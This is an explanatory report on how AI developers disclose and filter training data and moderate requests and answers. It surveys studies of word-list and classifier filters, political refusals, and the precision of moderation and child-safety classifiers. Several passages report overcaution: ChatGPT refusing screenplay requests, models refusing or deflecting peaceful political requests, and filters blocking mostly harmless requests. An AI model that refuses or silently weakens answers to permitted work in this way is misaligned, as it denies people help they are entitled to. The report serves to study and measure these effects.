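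| How it deals with biases in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How and why it made the key design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | Range only | Range only |

If the company behind the homework chatbot had built it on another developer's model, the company should receive the description of cleaning and filtering without having to ask. It could then check whether the developer had removed pages about explosives, if the 300 words were detailed enough, but it would not learn the reasons for the developer's choices.

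Regulators receive a provider's documentation only on request. Each request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items the office strictly needs. A provider's written explanation of why it trained a model as it did may therefore never leave the company. Confidentiality rules bind any officials who read it.

### What Bartz v. Anthropic revealed

Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to be vague about their training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the company's use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, which doesn't require the author's permission, covered training a model on books and scanning books the company had bought, but not keeping pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

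The case revealed details that no system card or training-data statement had contained. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books from three collections, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world", and it bought printed books and destroyed them while scanning them.

Anthropic's California statement mentions none of this, as Johnston points out. It acknowledges only that the data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". Johnston believes the collections belong in the statement because AB 2013 covers models released since 2022. He may be right, but the law covers only data used for training, and a company can download a book without training a released model on it. The scanned books are a stronger example because Anthropic acquired them for training. They don't obviously fit either of the sources Johnston found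 in the statement, which are web crawling and commercial arrangements with third parties.

Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic's legal position depended on where its copies came from, and "sources or owners" is the first item on California's list of required disclosures. A developer that names a pirate library there gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, but it can reveal almost nothing by writing "publicly available data" instead. One stated aim of the EU's public summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so companies have to write it partly for people who may sue them.

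Developers with little to fear from disclosure can be more exact. Bria, which trained its image model only on licensed pictures, reported 479 million images, although the template required only a size range. But a company whose sources are all legal may still write a vague summary to hide them from competitors, so vagueness isn't evidence of piracy.

### Will Orr's objection

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of sources would not explain why a dataset's makers included them, which leaves outsiders little basis for challenging those choices. In Orr's example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which ones they fetch first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary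 that lists "publicly available web data" does not disclose how the crawlers chose pages or which kinds they favoured.

Orr also thinks that documentation tends to make dataset building look more orderly than it was. People build datasets by trial and error, then describe the work as a series of sensible steps, so decisions that could have gone the other way look inevitable. Requiring longer lists would not solve that problem.

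Orr is right about the published statements, but the laws do require developers to give some reasons. Item 9 of the California law requires them to state the purpose of any data cleaning, and OpenAI gave one that would suit any dataset. The European form has an entry for exactly what Orr wants, but only regulators can obtain the answer.

The case for summaries is that people need to know what is in the training data before they can ask why developers chose it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which supports California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large companies control the information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can reduce that control. An illustrator who learns that Grok's data include images from X knows where to start asking questions. People can object to the removal of sexual health pages only if they know the pages are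 missing.

Trade secrecy is a better argument for withholding some facts than others. The exact mix of sources may well be valuable, because a competitor could copy it. A plain account of what a safety filter removes, and why, would probably help competitors much less. IBM has published its eight filtering steps and the purpose of each, and still sells its models. Some details of a filter for weapons information would have to stay private because they could help people get round it, but a developer's reasons for treating a contraception leaflet as sensitive don't carry that risk.

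What people outside the company can do about missing data depends on why the data were left out. Suppose a support group for abuse survivors learns that a model's training data contain nothing from its forum. If the forum's own robots.txt file kept the crawler out, the group can change the file. If a quality rule removed the posts because they were short and badly spelled, or a classifier mistook them for abusive content, only the developer can fix the problem, and the group would need to know whether to complain about the rule or the classifier.

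## What filtering training data removes: the C4 web corpus and DALL·E 2

Outsiders can rarely measure what a training-data filter removes. They can for C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train a language model called T5, because anyone can download it with or without its most disputed filter. In 2022, OpenAI also published measurements of some side effects of filtering DALL·E 2's training images. Both cases are old by AI standards, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have found similar problems in other filters.

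### C4's list of banned words

C4 is a filtered version of a web snapshot that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. The filters removed placeholder text, very short pages, lines without closing punctuation, and pages that a language detector rated as less than 99% likely to be English. They also removed every page that contained any entry from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

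The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A mistake there does little harm, because people can still type the word. The list includes slurs, but also "sex" and "porn", and C4's makers applied it regardless of context. The filter would therefore remove a school's page about sex education but keep a hateful page that avoided the listed words.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so this kind of rule disproportionately removes long documents, whatever their subject.

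Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the removed pages and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and baby care. Some of the remaining pages contained hate speech, but many had nothing to do with the offensive language that the filter was supposed to remove.

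The list also affected some dialects of English far more than others:

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures are estimates because the researchers couldn't know who had written each page. They used a model that had learned which words are typical of each dialect from 60 million tweets and US census data. The model may misjudge pages that don't read like tweets. Part of the gap probably comes from words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as a slur that many Black Americans use among themselves without offence.

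However, the list explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07% of the finished collection, and the published figures imply that they would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage must come from the web pages that Common Crawl collected, the earlier filters or the way the model assigned dialects.

For words about identity, Dodge and colleagues used a measure called pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

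PMI = log [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

A score of zero means that pages with the word are no more likely to be removed than other pages, and a higher score means they are more likely to be. Of the 22 search patterns tested, those for sexual orientation had the highest scores. These included "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", so the list seems to remove pages about sexuality in general. The scores rank the words but don't give the share of pages removed.

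The researchers also read samples of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. A more careful filter would have kept these pages but might well have removed most of the others.

The list also affected T5's vocabulary of words and word pieces. T5's developers built that vocabulary from the filtered text, so it has no single piece for "sex", which is split into "s" and "ex".

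### How OpenAI filtered the images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training images with a classifier instead of a word list. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company first wrote descriptions of the violent and sexual images it wanted to remove. For each category, it then collected a few hundred images that fitted the description and a few hundred that did not, and trained the classifier on them.

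OpenAI then improved the classifier by having people label the images it was most likely to misclassify. To find false positives, they labelled images that the classifier had flagged at a very cautious setting. To find violent or sexual images the classifier had missed, OpenAI searched for images similar to ones it had already got wrong.

OpenAI set the final threshold to favour recall (the share of unwanted images that the filter catches) over precision (the share of removed images that are unwanted). It reasoned that it could teach a model more later, but could not easily make a model forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

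To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less graphic material, as intended. But when OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", that copy produced almost only men, while the copy trained on the original data produced more men than women.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share for "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. That drop seems too small to explain the missing female chief executives. The loss may have been much larger for some kinds of picture than for others, which an average over all captions would not show.

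OpenAI suggested two possible reasons the classifier removed more pictures of women than of men. The dataset may have shown women in sexualized settings more often, and the classifier may have been biased. A better classifier would reduce the bias, but even a perfect one would remove more pictures of women if more of them were sexual.

### Correcting the balance by reweighting

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI changed how much each remaining image counted in training. In its example, a dataset has 100 photos each of cats and dogs, and a filter removes 50 cat photos and 75 dog photos. A model trained on the remaining 75 photos would probably draw cats about twice as often as dogs. If each dog photo counts twice, cats and dogs carry equal weight again.

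OpenAI didn't want to pick out every affected group by hand, so it trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the original dataset or the filtered one. It used equal samples from both. In the example, dogs make up half of the original photos and a third of the filtered ones, so a perfect guess for a dog photo would be a 60% chance of "original". The weight is the probability of "original" divided by the probability of "filtered":

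- dog photo: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5
- cat photo: 0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75

Dogs again count twice as much as cats, although nobody specified which animal the filter affected more. OpenAI deliberately kept this second classifier fairly simple because a very powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving photo the same weight, leaving the imbalance uncorrected.

After the reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. But OpenAI aimed only to undo the filter's effect, and the original data was already skewed towards men in pictures of chief executives. Reweighting also can't bring back pictures that the filter removed. For example, if the filter had mistaken every photo of breastfeeding for sexual content, there would be none left to give more weight to.

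For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. It reported that this kept more images in the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

OpenAI removed near-duplicate images from DALL·E 2's training data because the model sometimes reproduced pictures it had seen in many versions. This cut almost a quarter of the dataset, more than filtering for harm did, and it included pictures with real differences, such as the same clock at different times of day. People who compared the results slightly preferred the model trained without the duplicates.

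In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on about 8 million images, with and without the 96,000 that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. On a set of prompts designed mostly to provoke unsafe pictures, filtering reduced the share of unsafe results from 20.6% to 16.6%, with no measurable loss of quality. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe with or without filtering. The filtered model could probably still combine harmless things it had learned into unsafe pictures.

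### Whose writing counts as good

Many developers also filter text for quality. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. The classifier gave higher scores to pages that more closely resembled the first group.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was larger or in a richer, more urban or better-educated area. Each effect was small. Where local house prices were twice as high, the average score was about one percentage point higher, and the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

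Subject matter had a much bigger effect. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. A student who wrote well about her own family's cooking would still be at a disadvantage.

The filter's scores bore little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. For English exam essays, the exam question explained far more of the variation in the filter's scores than the examiner's mark did. The filter also rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction.

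Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no collection of text suits every purpose. A developer building a news summarizer has good reason to prefer text that resembles news, but a chatbot for teenagers has to handle the kind of writing that this filter scored low.

### Harm filters in recent surveys

Developers kept using word lists and toxicity classifiers after these findings. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers still remove only a small amount of harmful text with simple rules, such as blocking certain web addresses or explicit profanity. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones describe their filters only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is typical in that it mentions removing "not safe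 for work" content without defining the term or giving an amount. OpenAI's and xAI's cards use similar phrases, also without definitions or amounts.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024, counting how many mentions of named people each one removed. Their "post-colonial" group consists of people from formerly colonized countries and from minorities such as African Americans. The table shows six of the seven.

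| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| HateBase, a list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText, a toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
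| Quality filter modelled on popular web articles | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Within each group, the harm filters removed women at least as often as men, and usually more often. Some of this gap reflects real differences in content, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was "pornographic actor". The quality filters did the opposite, and on a far larger scale. The quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove harmful text.

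The study covers only people well known enough to appear in public databases such as Wikidata. Its results may not hold for the private individuals who appear in forum posts and local news.

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) analysed 72,659 sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. C4's list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages would be much lower for the web as a whole, because the comparison included only sentences flagged by at least one filter. HateBase flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, so the pattern depends on which words are in the list.

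Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. One flagged sentence praised a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as the most compelling characters in a story. The 88.5% figure isn't a false positive rate for the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone who might be offended or left out.

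### Narrower filters for weapons knowledge

Since 2025, researchers have also tested filters meant to keep a model from learning about one dangerous subject. These filters are easier to evaluate than filters for "toxic" or "sensitive" text, because researchers can test what the model knows about the subject.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model retained some of the material, and because even the unfiltered model scored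 poorly, the result may not carry over to a much stronger one. Scores on harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about a filter meant to remove biology text that could help with weapons. The researchers collected suspicious terms from about 24,000 scientific papers and flagged any document containing at least two of them. They removed every flagged document from some versions of the training data, and for others they used a classifier to choose which to keep. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on each version and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

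| | No filter | Term list only | Term list, with the classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed in main training | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed in the final stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Risky biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Risky biology, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

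When the filtered models couldn't compare the options, they scored little better than chance. They still lacked the missing knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor how people use or retrain them.

The filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The labelled papers were harder to obtain. They came from an existing project whose makers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could change a model in unpredictable ways that standard tests don't cover.

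The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, so a web search could undo much of the protection. The researchers point out that this can also be useful, because a company could train a model without the risky biology information and give only trusted scientists access to a database that contains it.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two projects in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suggest that a model needs precise facts found in only a few documents to help with a weapon, but can pick up rudeness or a habit of going along with harmful requests almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

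Even knowledge filters don't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a test in which filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models. It adds that developers often don't say in their cards how much data they removed, which makes it hard to compare a filter that failed with one that worked.

### Four decisions that involve judgement

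Someone has to decide what to remove, which examples to learn from, where to set the threshold and which mistakes to accept.

The name of a filter category can be misleading. The most common matches for HateBase in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", all of which could easily appear in a history of plantation life. Of the two toxicity classifiers that flagged the most text, one flagged only 36% of the sentences that the other did. A developer who chooses between such tools is therefore also choosing what counts as toxic, perhaps without realizing it.

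A classifier learns that definition from labelled examples. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Swiss model's developers had too few toxic examples, so they counted any toxicity score above zero as harmful. Their classifier therefore learned to put mild insults and death threats in the same category. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they used a Claude model to write some. The classifier that did best on these synthetic documents did not help with real ones. Adding it to the chosen filter even made the trained model slightly better at answering the dangerous questions.

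Labels also depend on who or what assigns them. In Friedrich and colleagues' image experiment, one classifier flagged 1.2% of the pictures, while 14.7% were flagged by at least one of four classifiers. Removing that 14.7% reduced unsafe results only from 16.6% to 13.6%.

The threshold can matter as much as the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on data without documents that scored above 0.0105, and another on data without those that scored above 0.5. Raising the threshold reduced the share of documents removed in the final stage from 4.96% to 2.02%. A card that named the classifier but not the threshold would not distinguish the two models.

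Apertus's developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This rule is unusually clear, but removing the same share from every language can have very unequal effects. If only 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of those removed are harmless, whereas if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents remain.

Deciding which filtering errors to accept also means deciding who is harmed by them. OpenAI preferred losing harmless images to keeping harmful ones because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing small pieces of text instead of whole documents, lends this some support by finding that a developer could restore useful but risky knowledge fairly easily. But developers will restore only what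 they know is missing. OpenAI noticed the lost images of women because it tested for them, whereas the makers of C4 left others to find out what their list had removed.

### Unfiltered data isn't neutral either

Developers cannot avoid value judgements by leaving their data unfiltered, because the web reflects who writes on it, what they write about and which pages a crawler reaches. DALL·E 2's training data was already skewed towards male chief executives before OpenAI filtered it.

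Text that remains after filtering can also be slanted. Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A model trained partly on C4 also linked good qualities to Jewish people far more often than to Arab people, though the researchers didn't prove that the wording in C4 caused this. The gap in wording almost disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera, a news network based in Qatar, so the choice of sources can matter as much as the filter.

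Filtering can also reduce bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that small models were significantly less biased, but performed slightly worse, when the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful were removed. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic text itself contributed to the bias.

Few people would object to removing placeholder text, duplicate pages or images of child sexual abuse, and most would accept removing instructions for making nerve gas. If "filters embed values" means only that someone preferred one outcome to another, it is true of these removals too and is a weak criticism.

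But agreement about the clearest cases doesn't settle the borderline ones. The same facts about a virus can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely a filter can separate the two uses. It is therefore more useful to object to particular errors, such as removing 42% of the pages in one dialect, and to developers who don't look for them.

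Checking what a filter removes can be quick. OpenAI counted keywords in hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes, and any developer could compare such counts before and after filtering. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, attributes companies' silence to worries about competition and copyright. O'Brien and colleagues kept their filtered dataset private as a precaution, but they published the filter's code, its thresholds and the share of documents it removed.

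## What filtering requests and answers blocks

Developers filter data before training a model, and they can also filter the requests people send to the finished model and the answers it gives. Outsiders can study this second kind of filtering more easily, because anyone can send a request and see the response, but it is harder to work out why they got that response.

### What the user sees

When a user doesn't get the answer they wanted, the cause may be a refusal the model learned in training, a separate filter added at deployment, or a change made to the answer without telling the user.

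| | What happens | What the user sees | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | Training has made the model likely to decline | A refusal in the model's own words, which may vary between attempts | Wherever the model runs, including downloaded copies |
| Deployment filter | A separate program flags the request or the answer | A standard notice, an error, an answer that disappears, or an answer from a fallback model | Only in products that use the filter |
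| Silent change | The system gives a vaguer, weaker or less complete answer | What looks like a normal answer | Depends on whether the cause is the model's training or another part of the system |

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's filter behaved in late 2023. ChatGPT wrote its whole answer first. If the filter then flagged the text, ChatGPT either highlighted it in orange with a warning, or removed it and showed a red notice. The filter checked the question and the answer separately, so a user's question could be removed from the screen and still get an answer.

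OpenAI's image generators also have filters before and after a picture is drawn. In its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI calls a block before the model draws anything an "upstream refusal" and a block on the finished picture "downstream blocking". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the later version has both, and users never see a picture that the second filter blocks. Someone whose harmless request is blocked at this second stage may blame their wording when the problem was what the model happened to draw.

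When a safeguard silently weakens an answer, users can't tell whether the model was restricted or has little knowledge of the subject. The exception is when the developer announces the safeguard, as Anthropic did with the hidden one in Fable 5.

### Television plots and therapy sessions

The audit by Mahomed and colleagues grew out of the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, in which AI use was a major issue. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write scripts for existing television shows, and it often refused, citing OpenAI's content rules. They then set out to measure how much popular television the filter would flag.

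Researchers collected up to three plot summaries for each of the 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular shows. They replaced the names of characters and leading actors so that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 couldn't simply recall the episodes. The models wrote 9,927 scripts from these summaries. The researchers then ran these scripts and 81 real ones from the same shows through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that outside programmers can also use.

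The endpoint flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts, 17.2% of GPT-4's and 69% of the real ones. Violence was a common reason. It flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG (parental guidance suggested) and 71% of those from shows rated TV-14. ChatGPT was open to 13-year-olds at the time, so the filter was stricter than television for many stories.

These are not false positive rates, because a crime drama usually does contain violence and the classifier may well have been right about the content. A high violence score doesn't show whether OpenAI meant to stop violence in a screenplay, which is what matters here.

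The large gap between real and generated scripts probably has more than one cause. Real scripts tend to be longer, which gives a filter more to flag. The models may also have written tamer versions of the same plots. Mahomed and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT increasingly build the filtering into the writing itself. If that happened here, the figure of about 18% leaves out every scene the models softened, and a user would see only a rather mild script.

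Flagged content isn't necessarily blocked. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results to filter content, have a request reviewed or act against an account. In 2023 the API returned a script whether or not the moderation endpoint flagged it.

The models in this audit are long out of date, and the filter may have changed too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) follows moderation over time, which can reveal changes that a single audit would miss.

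Therapy clients, like screenwriters, can have good reason to mention violence or sex. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran moderation systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google on the content of real therapy sessions. They conclude that such filters could limit what a chatbot can do as a therapist. Clients may describe an assault or thoughts of suicide, which these systems are designed to detect, and a therapist who kept avoiding those subjects would be of little use to them.

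### Political subjects by developer, country and language

Governments as well as companies influence which political questions a model will answer. China requires generative AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pan and Xu, which found that models from Chinese developers refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

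*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that some models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But many models showed no clear pattern of this kind, including Wenxiaoyan, a popular chatbot in China. Most models also did not clearly refuse more often in the main language of their home country.

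Liu and colleagues tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, which releases models that anyone can download. The difference in political refusals between these groups depended on which models they included. A high refusal rate also can't distinguish a model with specific political restrictions from one that is cautious about everything. They therefore changed one detail of a request at a time and compared each model's answers across the different versions.

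The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when an otherwise identical request concerned China. A model that is only cautious about marches, by contrast, should refuse to write a leaflet inviting people to a peaceful march equally often whether the march takes place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it supported or opposed the government. The first factor affected refusals more. The models more often refused requests to mobilize people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government.

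Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could help people organize. Criticism can show a government where its officials are failing, but people who have learned to organize for one cause can organize for another.

The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some criticism that wouldn't help anyone organize, although they could distinguish it from content that would when the researchers tested this. Liu and colleagues had predicted such refusals because a developer that blocks too little risks breaking the rules, and may find it safer to block too much.

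In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to political requests were deflections, which avoid a request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would therefore underestimate how often the models failed to help in Chinese.

None of these results shows why a model refused a particular request. Chinese and American developers work under different laws, but they also use different training data, model designs and post-training methods. The experiments by Liu and colleagues show which details of a request the models respond to, but not how they came to respond that way. A refusal could come from a filter that applies a government rule, from the preferences of the people who judged answers during post-training, or from a lack of training material on the subject.

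The form of a refusal provides some evidence of whether a separate filter produced it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model generates itself. The same stock sentence after many different questions suggests a separate filter. Generated refusals are more ambiguous. Every model produced some, and Russia's YandexGPT, China's Qwen and France's Mistral did so significantly more often than the rest. But the count included some replies in which a model said it didn't know the politician, which may be true if the politician is obscure. Such replies could also be a form of censorship if a model makes up facts about some politicians but is careful about others.

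A filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, but a restriction in a model's weights stays in every downloaded copy unless someone trains it out. Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China even in open-weight models, which suggests that at least some restrictions are in the weights, though their experiments couldn't distinguish these from server filters. A firm in Brazil that builds a product on such a model could pass the restriction on to its customers without knowing it.

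### A million requests

Most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless, even when the filter targets something nearly everyone wants to stop. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. If its filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks 950 prohibited requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
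|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter makes the right decision about 99% of all requests, but only 8.7% of the requests it blocks are prohibited because, as with the homework chatbot, harmless requests are far more common than prohibited ones.

Catching more of the prohibited requests would hardly change this. Raising the share caught from 95% to 99% would block only 40 more. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked from 9,990 to 999, and almost half of all blocks would then be correct.

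The same filter would look much better on a service with more abuse, even though its error rates would be the same. If 100,000 of the million requests were prohibited, it would block 95,000 of them and 9,000 harmless ones, so 91% of its blocks would be correct.

In the original example, the filter blocks about 10.5 harmless requests for every prohibited one. This is reasonable if blocking a prohibited request prevents, on average, more than 10.5 times as much harm as a mistaken block causes. Blocking serious help with a biological weapon could easily prevent that much harm, but blocking a violent scene in a screenplay almost certainly wouldn't.

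Most people who ask a prohibited question about a virus may just be curious, or unable to do anything dangerous with the answer. Blocking them prevents little harm, so the case for a strict filter depends on how likely it is that the rare dangerous user would succeed with the model's help but fail without it.

A mistaken block does fairly little harm when a fallback model answers instead, as with Fable. It can do much more harm when it triggers one of the warnings that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2026 to interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A filter that was wrong nine times out of ten, like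 the one in the invented example, would be far too unreliable a basis for such a report unless a person checked each case first.

The harm from the 9,990 mistaken blocks also depends on who is blocked. Blocking requests from people in distress does more damage than blocking the same number of idle questions. If any one of the 50 prohibited requests that get through could lead to a disaster, the company needs other safeguards, no matter how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

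### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

Few developers publish the figures outsiders need to make this calculation for a real filter. OpenAI (2026) published some on November 16 in a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM. It offers the classifier free to organizations it approves. Hash-matching can find only copies of images investigators already know, whereas a classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that receives reports of CSAM, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier.

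The card reports the classifier's precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of abusive images it catches), and explains how raising one can lower the other. OpenAI gives results for photographs and AI-generated images, and breaks them down by estimated age, race and sex. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. ROOST makes free safety software, including Coop, a tool for reviewing and reporting flagged images.

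*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. A single average for all children would have hidden this gap. If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

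OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct, but the comparison doesn't establish what share of flags are correct. If a tenth of the existing tool's flags were correct, about a fifth of the classifier's would be, and reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless images.

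Companies that tried the classifier early reported results that are hard to compare:

- fal's reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
- invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases.
- SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

SafetyKit's figure is a form of recall, while fal's is precision at a cautious threshold. invideo AI's figure depends partly on when the company decides to ban someone. The mix of images also differs between services. OpenAI warns in the card that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The invented filter above shows one reason, since its precision rose from 8.7% to 91% only because prohibited requests became more common.

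Outside researchers welcomed the card because they had been asking for one. François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that nobody could say how well such tools worked. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images existed, and buyers often couldn't even find out how a tool worked. Some are trained on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, and can miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible. François and colleagues had seen organizations give up on child-safety tools because they couldn't evaluate them.

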